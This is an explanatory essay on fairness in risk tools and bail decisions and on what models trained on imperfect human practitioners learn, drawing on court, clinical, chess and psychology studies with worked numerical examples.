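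The proof shows that the error gap was unavoidable for a tool with predictive parity, but such a gap can still cause harm. If a higher-risk rating added 12 months to a sentence, then among defendants who would not be rearrested, Black defendants would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants. Differences in recorded criminal history do not fully explain the gap. After adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the severity of the charge, Chouldechova found that the odds of a false positive were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

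Both sides counted someone as a reoffender if police arrested the person again. In its validation study, Northpointe had used arrests that led to a charge, and ProPublica counted new arrests within two years, including for misdemeanours such as driving with an expired licence. Every percentage in the table therefore depends on whom the police arrested. Chouldechova acknowledges that these fairness tests could be misleading if police catch offenders at different rates in different groups.

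The two groups from the patrol example show how misleading fairness tests based on arrests could be. A perfect tool would flag exactly the 300 people in each group who will reoffend. Judged by arrests, 67 percent of the people it flags in group A would count as reoffenders, but only 33 percent in group B. Its false positive rate would appear to be 12.5 percent for group A and 22 percent for group B. The tool would fail both tests and look biased against group B, because that group's offenders are less likely to be caught. A tool that wrongly rated group A as twice as risky could pass the calibration test.

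Unequal policing could, in principle, account for the whole difference in Broward County's rearrest rates. If 60 percent of Black and white defendants alike had reoffended, and police had caught 85 percent of the Black reoffenders and 65 percent of the white ones, the recorded rates would be 51 and 39 percent. We cannot tell from the data whether anything like this happened. Arrests are probably a better measure of offending for violent crime, but even there ProPublica found that Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated as higher risk. The violence predictions were also much less reliable, as only 20 percent of the people flagged were later recorded as committing a violent offence.

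### Measuring discrimination by bail judges

Records of judges' decisions raise a similar problem, because a higher release rate for white defendants than for Black defendants might partly reflect real differences in risk. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, tried to separate discrimination from those differences using 595,186 New York City cases heard by 268 judges between 2008 and 2013. Among defendants in the same court at similar times, the release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants.

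Adjusting for criminal history and the current charge, as is usual, cuts the gap to 5.2 points. But this treats a long arrest record as a legitimate reason for detention even if the record partly reflects heavier policing. The economists instead wanted to compare Black and white defendants who would behave the same way if released. They defined misconduct as missing court or being arrested for a new crime before the case ended.

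Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants of each race.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit no misconduct if released | 800 | 700 |
| Number of these released | 680 (85%) | 525 (75%) |
| Would commit misconduct if released | 200 | 300 |
| Number of these released | 130 (65%) | 165 (55%) |
| Total released | 810 (81%) | 690 (69%) |

The overall gap is 12 points. Among defendants who would behave the same way, it is 10 points, so only 2 points come from the difference in risk. But because of selective labels, court records do not contain the figures of 200 and 300, and nobody can calculate the 10-point gap without them.

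The economists estimated these missing figures by comparing judges. New York assigns judges to arraignment shifts on a rota, so defendants get a judge almost at random, and judges working similar shifts should see similar defendants. Suppose judges who release 70, 80 and 90 percent of white defendants see misconduct rates of 14, 16 and 18 percent among those they release. Extending this trend to a "supremely lenient" judge who releases everyone gives an estimated rate of 20 percent, which is the missing 200 in 1,000. Because assignment is almost random, this rate applies to every judge's white defendants. The same procedure gives the figure for Black defendants.

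The economists' most conservative estimate is that 4.2 of the 6.8 points, or 62 percent, came from judges treating equally risky defendants differently. This difference in treatment could reflect prejudice or inaccurate stereotypes, but it also includes statistical discrimination, in which a judge uses race or something correlated with it to guess risk accurately.

The estimate depends on several assumptions. Judges must be assigned to cases as good as randomly within each court and period, which the researchers' checks broadly supported. No judge releases everyone, so the researchers had to extrapolate to what would happen if one did, though several methods led to similar conclusions. They also assume that preventing misconduct is the only legitimate reason to detain someone. New York judges were supposed to consider only the risk of missing court, but using that narrower definition did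 not change the main finding. Rearrests count as misconduct, so if police are quicker to rearrest Black defendants, the method treats this as a difference in risk. The 4.2 points therefore measure only the discrimination added at the bail hearing.

The bias was also widespread. About 96 percent of the judges released white defendants at a higher rate, and an estimated 87 percent made decisions that had a disparate impact after accounting for risk. A model trained on these judges' pooled decisions would therefore probably reproduce most of the bias.

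More experienced judges were not reliably less biased either. In New York, the disparities were larger among judges who were not newly appointed. But *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2017) found more bias among inexperienced and part-time judges in Miami and Philadelphia. That study measured bias only in borderline cases, so the findings do not necessarily conflict.

Training a model on defendants' behaviour did not remove racial bias. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) tested a model that predicted misconduct by defendants in New York without using race. When set to release as many people as the judges did, the model recommended releasing white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher than equally risky Black defendants.

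### Judging facts and judging rules

Another way to avoid copying judges' prejudices might be to have people label only the facts of each case and let software apply the rule. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023), a study led from MIT, tested whether this gives the same answers as asking people to judge the case directly.

The researchers made up four simple codes, covering office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in online forums. Each code listed three prohibited features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they collected 2,000 images or comments and recruited two groups of online workers to label them, with 20 workers from each group per item. One group never saw the code and said only whether each feature was present. The researchers turned these answers into descriptive labels by recording a violation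 if a worker marked any of the three features. The other group read the code and said whether the item broke it, which produced the normative labels.

Workers who judged the rule directly found fewer violations than the descriptive group's answers implied. Logically, the two methods should agree, because an item breaks the rule if it has any prohibited feature. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Telling the descriptive group about the setting, such as that the clothes were for an office or school, did not eliminate the difference.

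The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested them against the normative judgements on new items. In all four settings, the models trained on descriptive labels wrongly reported violations more often. Switching from normative to descriptive labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the training labels.

The gap may arise because people give others the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation. Mislabelling a dog as large is only a mistake, but saying that it breaks the building's rules could hurt its owner. Racial prejudice is an unlikely cause, since the gap was widest for meals and dogs. The workers were not judges and the rules were invented, so the size of the effect may be quite different in a real court. Still, someone labelling whether a defendant "threatened" a victim may apply the word more readily than a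 juror who knows that a conviction depends on it.

Balagopalan and colleagues recommend collecting new judgements for training, under conditions designed to limit bias, instead of using factual labels or old decisions. They acknowledge that this would cost much more than using existing court records.

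## What a model learns from good and bad practitioners together

Court and hospital records mix the work of good and bad practitioners. According to *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), most imitation-learning algorithms assume that everyone in the data acted optimally. When people did not, a model trained to copy their decisions learns the average of what they did. Developers can sometimes use that average to get better decisions than any of those people would make, but this mostly depends on the people making different mistakes.

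### Why copying produces an average

Suppose k practitioners produced the records, and write f_i(y|x) for the probability that practitioner i makes decision y in case x. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, assume that each case goes to one practitioner at random, with equal chances. Among cases that look like x, the share with decision y is then:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y|x) + f₂(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)]

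This is the blended policy that Weisenthal calls π₀, written out person by person.

*From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) uses hospital patients with heart failure who develop a kidney injury as its test case. Diuretics clear the excess fluid, but too high a dose can leave the organs short of blood, and doctors disagree about how much to give. Suppose three doctors would raise the dose for 90, 60 and 30 percent of patients with the same record. If each doctor treats a third of these patients, the records will show a raised dose for 60 percent of them. Statisticians call this figure the propensity score, and Gutman and colleagues say that it "encodes the actual clinical practice".

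Training pushes a model towards the same 60 percent. The usual penalty for each case, called cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the recorded decision. If the model assigns probability q to raising the dose, its average penalty is −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q). This is lowest at q = 0.6, where the slope, −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), is zero and the penalty is 0.67. A model that exactly copied the doctor who raises the dose 90 percent of the time would have a penalty of 0.98, even if she were the best of the three.

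Now let R(f) be the average quality of the decisions that policy f produces, on whatever scale one cares about. If a model makes each decision as often as it appears in the records, its quality is:

R(model) = (1/k) × [R(f₁) + R(f₂) + … + R(f_k)]

The model's accuracy is the average of the accuracies of the practitioners in its data, so it is never more accurate than the best of them. Zhang and colleagues state this as their Proposition 1. If three doctors are right 90, 70 and 50 percent of the time, the model will be right 70 percent of the time, the same as a patient could expect from picking one of the three doctors at random.

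The proof assumes that all practitioners see the same mix of cases and that chance alone decides who handles each one. It also assumes that every type of case appears in the training data, that the data are unlimited, and that the model can fit any pattern. Unequal caseloads alone don't change the result much. Practitioners with more cases count for more, but a weighted average still cannot exceed the largest value in it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the result could fail if practitioners were not assigned at random, for instance if each tended to handle the cases they were best at.

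### How a vote can beat every voter

Proposition 1 covers models that give each answer with the probability they have learned for it. Much software does not work this way. An ordinary classifier reports only the most probable label, and developers can make a language model behave similarly by sampling at a low temperature. Temperature sampling usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. At 0.5, probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent become 78, 20 and 2 percent. At 0.1, the first answer has a probability of more than 99.9 percent.

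As the temperature approaches zero, the model always gives the practitioners' most common answer. Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, although the winning answer needs only more support than any other, and a practitioner who wavers between two answers splits their vote between them. They prove that the model can outperform its best contributor at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always choosing the most common answer outperforms that contributor.

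This can happen with only one practitioner. Someone who knows the right treatment but picks at random in a fifth of cases will still choose the right one most often, so their most common answer is always correct. It can also happen with specialists who are each right in their own field and guess elsewhere, because the guesses are spread over all the options while the informed answers are all the same.

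A vote can be right even when every voter is usually wrong. Suppose drug 2 is the best of three for a certain type of patient.

| | Drug 1 | Drug 2 (best) | Drug 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor P prescribes | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Doctor Q prescribes | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Pooled records | 30% | 40% | 30% |

Each doctor is right 40 percent of the time, and so is a model that samples its answers from the pooled records. A model that always gives the most common answer in those records is right every time. But if Doctor Q had the same habits as Doctor P, the pooled records would show drug 1 for 60 percent of patients, and the model that gives the most common answer would be wrong every time.

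### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on chess, where rating systems measure skill precisely. They took about a billion games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023 and trained three models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. They gave the models each game only as a string of text, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate each model, the researchers had it play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine, at three levels of difficulty.

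At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. A player rated 1500 would normally score more than 90% of the points against a player rated 1000. At a temperature of 1, neither model surpassed the players it had learned from, as Proposition 1 predicts. The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players at any temperature.

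Most of the improvement seems to have come from avoiding blunders. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23 to 30 percent. It raised the average chance of winning, as Stockfish estimated it, by only about 2 percentage points per position, and a few positions accounted for much of this gain. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then carelessly lose a queen, but different players do this in different ways, so the sensible move is still the most common.

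The researchers think the third model failed because its players were too alike. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random errors. Presumably few 1500 players have the knowledge they would need to play better, so a vote among them cannot supply it. As support, the researchers found that players' choices in the same position varied less in the datasets with higher rating limits. They could check only positions that came up more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game, so the explanation is plausible but not firmly established. They also stress that low-temperature sampling only removes errors, and that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the ability of human experts.

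### When practitioners make the same mistakes

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, say that this method works as long as the experts' errors are uncorrelated, meaning that one expert's mistake doesn't make another expert more likely to make the same one. To test this, they simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places. Each expert knew a random 20 percent of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A small language model trained on the writing of 100 such experts answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, it did about as well as a single expert.

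Abreu and colleagues write that non-experts often share misconceptions, so their errors are "rarely uncorrelated". Suppose five practitioners must each choose between two treatments, and each is wrong in 30 percent of cases. A majority vote will be right 84 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but only 70 percent of the time, the same as any one of them, if they are all wrong about the same patients.

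Shared errors are worse when they affect one group more than another. Suppose practitioners choose correctly between two treatments 80 percent of the time for patients in group A and 40 percent for patients in group B. Within each group, the patients have identical records and need the same treatment.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioners choose the right treatment | 80% | 40% |
| A model that samples from what it learned is right | 80% | 40% |
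| A model that always gives the commonest answer is right | 100% | 0% |

The vote removes the practitioners' occasional errors about group A and their occasional correct decisions about group B. If 90 percent of patients belonged to group A, overall accuracy would rise from 76 to 90 percent, and a developer who looked only at that number would see a large improvement.

Testing the model against the records would hide the problem, as with the nurses' biased scores, even if each group were tested separately. In group B, a model that always gives the most common answer matches the recorded decision 60 percent of the time, while a model that samples its answers matches it only 52 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6). The first model would therefore get the better score, even though it is wrong about every patient in group B.

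Adding a few good practitioners to the data may not help. Suppose one practitioner in ten is an expert who is right about group B 95 percent of the time, while the other nine are right 40 percent of the time. The pool as a whole is right 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 40 = 45.5 percent of the time. A model that copies the pool's mix of answers gains 5.5 percentage points from the expert, but a model that always gives the most common answer is still wrong for everyone in group B. With two experts in ten, the pool would be right 51 percent of the time, and the most common answer would be right for everyone. That margin is too thin to rely on in practice, because the wrong treatment would still be more common in nearly four in ten samples of 100 patients from group B.

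The jump from 0 to 100 percent happens because the practitioners are equally likely to err on every patient in the group. If they were always right about a recognisable 40 percent of group B and always wrong about the rest, taking the most common answer would leave accuracy at 40 percent. Real data probably fall between these two cases.

Following the majority decision can also make two groups equal by leaving both worse off. In violent felony cases, New York judges followed the release score's recommendations to release for 26 percent of Black defendants and 43 percent of white defendants. Suppose these cases looked alike on paper apart from race, and a model always gave the judges' most common answer. Because both rates are below half, the model would follow none of the recommendations. The racial gap would disappear, but every defendant would be worse off than under a typical judge. If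 the judges had instead followed the recommendations for 45 percent of Black defendants and 55 percent of white defendants, the same model would have released all the white defendants and none of the Black ones.

A recent test of language models shows how a majority vote can fall short when errors overlap. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average, though some overlap is inevitable with only three wrong options. Taking the majority answer gave 84.3 percent accuracy, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a majority vote can't identify which model is right. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting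 does not help. That slightly understates its value, since the vote was less accurate than the best four models but well above the 15-model average of about 75 percent.

Shared errors matter less if the people who know most about a type of case also handle most of those cases. Abreu and colleagues replace the equal shares in the mixture formula with g(i|x), the probability that practitioner i was the one who handled case x. They prove that, with two practitioners a and b, a model that learns this mixture can beat both only if the following is positive on average across cases:

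(quality of a's decision − quality of b's decision) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))

In other words, each practitioner must tend to handle the cases where they do better than the other. In a second simulation, a model trained on enough experts was almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew as little as 1 percent of the facts, as long as they wrote mostly about what they knew. In the two-group example, the most common answer for group B becomes right once the expert has treated more than about 18 percent of that group's patients, which a specialist clinic might well achieve. Court records are less promising because New York judges are assigned cases almost at random. This lets economists measure the judges' bias, but it also means that g(a|x) and g(b|x) barely depend on the case, so the average is close to zero.

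### Models of a single judge

A simple equation fitted to one expert's judgments can be more accurate than the expert. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the work of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had read the personality test results of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear equation that predicted the ratings from the test's 11 scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. Even so, 25 of the 29 equations predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they copied.

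The table gives correlations with the actual diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement.

| | Psychologists | Linear models of them |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Typical | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |

Goldberg explains the improvement by people's inconsistency. A bored or tired psychologist may rate the same test results differently on different days, while an equation always gives the same answer. Two formulas make this precise:

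accuracy of the model = G × Rₑ

accuracy of the judge = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + insight the equation misses

Here G measures how closely the judge's equation agrees with the best possible one, Rₑ is how well the best equation predicts the diagnosis, and Rₛ is how closely the judge's ratings follow the judge's own equation. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68 and Rₑ was 0.46, which multiply to give the model an accuracy of 0.31. Rₛ was 0.77, so departing from the equation lowered the psychologist's accuracy by about 0.07. Some of those departures reflected real insight, which raised it by nearly 0.05, leaving the psychologist slightly less accurate than the model.

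Modelling did not improve the average rating of all 29 psychologists, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) distinguishes this inconsistency from a lasting personal bias, which only other people's judgements can average away. It estimates that inconsistency makes up at least 20 percent of a person's error when they repeat a guess immediately, and at least 49 percent when they repeat it three weeks later. A model of one judge therefore keeps that judge's bias, and a model of many judges keeps any bias they share. Goldberg quotes a warning from 1965 that if judges have "common misconceptions" about a piece of information, a model of them will misuse that information too.

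The judge's expertise may not even be the reason the model succeeds. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared models of judges with equations whose weights Dawes and a colleague had chosen at random, fixing only whether each feature should raise or lower the prediction. In one study, psychology students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades from ten measures, such as test scores. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Models of their predictions reached 0.50, random weights 0.51, and equal weights 0.60. Equal weights beat the models of judges in all five studies Dawes compared.

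Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing which features matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them. If so, a model of a judge depends most on those choices, and prejudice can enter through them. If police officers treat "furtive movements" as a sign of a weapon, an equation fitted to their decisions will do so more consistently than they do.

The gains are also modest, at least for experts. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks. In roughly four tasks out of five, the model did at least as well as the person. On average, the model's correlation with the right answer was 0.07 higher than the person's. The gain was 0.12 for novices, 0.03 for experts and zero in medicine. Correcting for measurement error produced larger estimates. Kaufmann and Wittmann considered the differences between fields and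 levels of expertise too uncertain to support firm conclusions. Economists later found that a model of New York's bail judges outperformed the judges, so the effect also occurs outside psychology tests.

In one of the medical studies, three pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They scored nine features of each biopsy, then rated the overall severity of the disease. Dawes reports that their severity ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. Models that copied their ratings did no better. But an equation fitted to the patients' survival times predicted survival from the same nine features, so the pathologists had recorded useful information that neither they nor the models used.

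In Goldberg's study, the best model of a single psychologist reached 0.43, while the average of all 29 psychologists reached 0.35. Copying the right psychologist would therefore have worked better than averaging all of them, but Goldberg could identify that psychologist only because he knew the patients' actual diagnoses.

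## Whether the best practitioners can be identified

Hospitals and courts rarely have a set of correct answers like the diagnoses Goldberg used. They know what happened to the patients each doctor treated and the defendants each judge released, and a developer who wants to copy only the best practitioners has to identify them from those outcomes.

### Skill and strictness

Practitioners differ in skill, but a simple comparison of their records can hide this. A radiologist who diagnoses pneumonia more often than a colleague may be better at spotting it or just more willing to diagnose it from a doubtful X-ray. The economists David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu tried to separate skill from willingness to diagnose, using more than 4 million potential cases. According to SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Chan and Gentzkow are senior fellows, they compared how often each radiologist diagnosed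 pneumonia with how many cases that radiologist missed.

To see why this helps, suppose three radiologists each read the X-rays of 1,000 similar patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia.

| | Radiologist A | Radiologist B | Radiologist C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients diagnosed | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Sick patients diagnosed | 80 | 90 | 70 |
| Sick patients missed | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Healthy patients diagnosed | 20 | 60 | 80 |

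A and B might be equally skilled, with B missing fewer cases and raising more false alarms because B sets a lower bar for diagnosis. But C diagnoses as many people as B and misses three times as many cases. C also misses more cases than A, despite diagnosing more people. A lower bar should reduce misses, so strictness cannot explain C's record. In the real data, skill accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation in missed cases.

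Measuring skill this way requires assumptions about how people reach decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, avoided some of these assumptions by comparing each bail judge with an algorithm. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges heard in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain, which they could override for any reason. They detained 12 percent of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released, and released 54 percent of those it would have detained.

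The economists compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a lenient judge releases 95 percent of defendants, and 16 percent of those released miss court or are rearrested. A strict judge releases 75 percent, and 14 percent of those released do. The strict judge's misconduct rate should be lower, because that judge releases only the defendants who look safest. Suppose the algorithm's misconduct rate would be 17 percent if it released 95 percent of defendants and 12 percent if it released 75 percent. The lenient judge then did 1 percentage point better than the algorithm and the strict judge did 2 points worse, so the lenient judge is the better predictor.

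Nobody can observe the algorithm's figures directly because of selective labels. Angelova and her co-authors estimated them by extrapolating across judges, as Arnold and colleagues did in New York, and repeated this for defendants below each of a series of risk-score cutoffs.

They found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69 percent did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the algorithm. Of the people the judges released, 15.9 percent committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if every defendant had been released. That estimate could easily be off by a percentage point, but it suggests that the judges were jailing people who were no riskier than those they released.

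The remaining 10 percent, or about six judges, did better than the algorithm, though allowing for statistical error, the number could be anywhere from none to about a dozen. The better judges generally also had a smaller gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who would have behaved the same way.

### Patients who differ

The bail study can compare judges because the court's rota sends similar defendants to each of them. Most doctors see different kinds of patients from one another, and the best doctors may attract the hardest cases. In this example, Doctor A is better than Doctor B with both mild and severe cases.

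| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 200, of whom 4 die (2%) | 800, of whom 32 die (4%) |
| Severe cases | 800, of whom 120 die (15%) | 200, of whom 40 die (20%) |
| All cases | 1,000, of whom 124 die (12.4%) | 1,000, of whom 72 die (7.2%) |

A developer who ranked doctors by overall mortality would copy the wrong one if the best doctor lost more patients only because those patients were sicker. The developer can compare doctors on similarly severe cases if the records show severity, but no adjustment will recover severity that doctors notice and don't write down.

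Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, encountered this problem with the records of 950 patients at the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a language model to look up facts about a patient and then recommend a first treatment. A second model scored it on the information it gathered and on how well its recommendation and reasoning matched the oncologist's. The researchers suggest that pooled records may mix different "clinician practice phenotypes", meaning habits in how doctors gather evidence, interpret it and choose treatments. For example, one oncologist might regularly accept more side effects for a stronger treatment than a colleague would.

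Unlike the Boston triage table, these records show who made each decision. The three oncologists with the most patients in the test data had 47, 33 and 23. The model's average scores on their patients were 0.63, 0.55 and 0.64, where 1 is perfect. The second score may be lower because that oncologist has unusual habits or had patients who were harder to plan for. Chen and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations because each oncologist treated a different set of patients. They would need to compare the oncologists' decisions about patients in similar condition. Even then, the score would measure how closely the model matched each oncologist's decisions, not how well the patients did.

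### Luck

Even if every doctor saw the same mix of patients, a doctor's record would still be partly luck. Suppose each doctor has treated 100 patients, and doctors' true patient mortality rates average 10 percent with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, so about two thirds of doctors have a true rate between 9 and 11 percent.

The share of 100 patients who die varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 points. Variances (squared standard deviations) add up, so the recorded death rates have a variance of 1² from skill plus 3² from chance. The total variance is 10, of which skill accounts for only a tenth, and the standard deviation is 3.16 points.

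In a bell-shaped distribution, the top tenth lies 1.755 standard deviations from the average, taken as a group. The best-looking tenth of doctors will therefore show a mortality rate of about 10 − 1.755 × 3.16 = 4.45 percent. Statisticians estimate the true rate by shrinking the gap between the recorded rate and the average:

true rate ≈ average + [skill variance / (skill variance + luck variance)] × (recorded rate − average)

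The estimated true death rate for these doctors' patients is 10 + 0.1 × (4.45 − 10), or about 9.4 percent, which is only slightly better than the average of 10 percent. Their recorded rate of 4.45 percent makes them look more than twice as good as their colleagues. More patients per doctor would make the recorded rates much more reliable.

| | 100 patients each | 2,500 patients each |
|---|---|---|
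| Standard deviation due to luck | 3 points | 0.6 points |
| Share of the variance due to skill | 10% | 74% |
| Recorded mortality of the apparent top tenth | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| True mortality of the apparent top tenth | 9.4% | 8.5% |
| Share of them who truly belong in the top tenth | 22% | 63% |

A perfect ranking would find a group with a true rate of 8.2 percent, and ranking doctors on 2,500 patients each achieves most of the possible improvement. But few doctors have treated that many comparable patients. The busiest oncologist in the colon-cancer study would have treated about 310 of its 950 patients, if they treated the same share of all patients as of the test patients.

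The bail judges heard about 610 cases each on average and released about 500 of those defendants. With that many releases, chance alone gives a judge's misconduct rate a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, which is large compared with the average gap of 2.4 points between the judges and the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues say that their estimates are generally too imprecise to assess individual judges reliably, so they could estimate how many judges beat the algorithm but not say with confidence which ones. They corrected for luck with methods related to the shrinkage formula. Without a correction, noticeably more judges would have seemed to beat the algorithm.

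But the differences were not all luck. For the 54 judges with enough cases, the economists split each judge's record into an earlier and a later half. After allowing for noise, performance in the two halves correlated at 0.64.

To examine the better judges as a group, the study classed judges as "high-skill" if their estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90 percent. A judge with an 85 percent chance of being worse than the algorithm would pass this generous test, so the group probably includes some fairly ordinary judges.

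Years of experience, a law degree and a past career as a prosecutor did not predict who was in the high-skill group, and neither did gender, race or political affiliation. Former police officers were 25 points less likely to be in it, but that was the only significant result among the eight characteristics tested. With eight tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, at least one would be significant by chance about a third of the time, so a police background would be a weak basis for a developer to choose whom to copy.

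### Best at what, and for whom

A ranking also depends on what it measures. Currie and Macleod (2018) distinguish a doctor's skill at performing procedures from skill at diagnosis, which includes judging who needs a procedure. They found that doctors whose decisions respond more to the patient's condition get better results. A technically skilled surgeon might have very few complications while operating on many people who would have been fine without surgery. Software that advises on whether to operate should not copy that surgeon's decisions.

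The best practitioner on average may also be a poor choice for some patients. Suppose 90 percent of patients belong to group A and 10 percent to group B. One doctor is right for 95 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B, or 90.5 percent overall. Another is right for 88 percent of group A and 85 percent of group B, or 87.7 percent overall. Copying the first doctor, who ranks higher overall, would give group B wrong advice half the time.

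Ranking doctors separately for each group would avoid this, but luck would affect the rankings more because each would be based on fewer patients. In the mortality example, a doctor with 2,500 patients would have only 250 from group B. If doctors' true rates for that group had the same average and spread as their true rates overall, about 22 percent of the variance in the recorded rates would come from differences in skill, down from 74 percent.

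In the bail court, judges compared similarly with the algorithm on most of these aims. In each subgroup the economists checked, by race, age, education and severity of charge, at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. The results were similar when the economists counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only new violent arrests. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91 percent of judges did worse. But about a third of judges had smaller racial gaps than the algorithm, while only a tenth were more accurate. A developer who selected judges on fairness alone would therefore pick many who predict badly.

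Bail is an unusually easy case because the law in that city gives judges a single aim, to release most defendants while minimising misconduct. Angelova and her co-authors point out that sentencing judges may pursue several aims at once. A sentence can be meant to punish the offender, deter other people, protect the public or help the offender reform, and no later event shows whether the judge balanced these aims correctly.

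A lower rearrest rate does not show that a judge's sentences are right. Suppose one judge gives burglars six months in prison and another gives similar burglars two years. Three years after sentencing, the second judge's burglars will probably have fewer new arrests, if only because they spent most of that time locked up. A judge who thinks burglary deserves six months could accept those figures and still consider two years too long. Ranking sentencing judges by how closely they agree with their colleagues would not solve the problem either, since a judge who shared their prejudices would score well.

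Medicine has a milder version of the same problem. Chen and colleagues note that several treatments may be defensible for the same cancer patient, because doctors and patients weigh a drug's effectiveness against its side effects differently. Survival therefore measures only part of what they were trying to achieve.

### What the file leaves out

Even if a developer finds an excellent judge, the records may not contain what makes that judge excellent. For example, suppose 100 defendants have identical files, and 20 of them would miss court if released. Two judges each detain 20 people. The good judge notices something that nobody writes down and detains 15 of the 20 who would miss court, so only 5 of the 80 released miss court, or about 6 percent. The other judge guesses and detains only 4 of the 20, so 16 of the 80 released miss court, or 20 percent.

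The two judges look the same in the data because each detained 20 percent of the people with this file. A model trained on either judge's decisions will learn to detain 20 percent of these people, but it has no information about which ones to detain. As a result, 20 percent of the defendants it releases will miss court, even if it learned from the good judge. Always using the model's most probable answer would release everyone, and 20 percent would still miss court.

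The bail study tested this fairly directly. The economists trained one model to predict the high-skill judges' decisions and another to predict the low-skill judges' decisions. Both models used only the facts available to the original algorithm, such as prior arrests and age. The economists then estimated what the misconduct rate would be if each model made the decisions. The two rates were nearly identical at every observed release rate, and both were slightly higher than the original algorithm's. The high-skill judges did better than the model of their decisions, while the low-skill judges did worse than the model of theirs.

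This fits with the two groups' similar use of the recorded facts. Both groups were about 2 points more likely to release people charged with drug offences, and 13 to 15 points less likely to release people on probation or parole, than other defendants with the same risk score. None of the algorithm's inputs had a significantly different effect on the two groups' decisions. The high-skill judges' misconduct rates were 1.5 points lower than the algorithm's, and their use of these facts explained almost none of that advantage.

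The economists conclude that the better judges make good use of information the algorithm lacks. In a survey, high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while low-skill judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. Extra information can also make decisions worse. After someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, low-skill judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges' rate barely changed.

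However, the economists put judges in the high-skill group because few of the people they released got into trouble, and some of that was probably luck, which no model could copy. The judges also usually decided from a written report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant, so much of what they knew was on paper. This included whether the defendant was homeless and whether court staff had flagged a danger to others. When the economists gave the models these extra facts, the model of the high-skill judges improved a little and the model of the low-skill judges got a little worse, but the estimates were too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. Better records might make good judges somewhat easier to copy.

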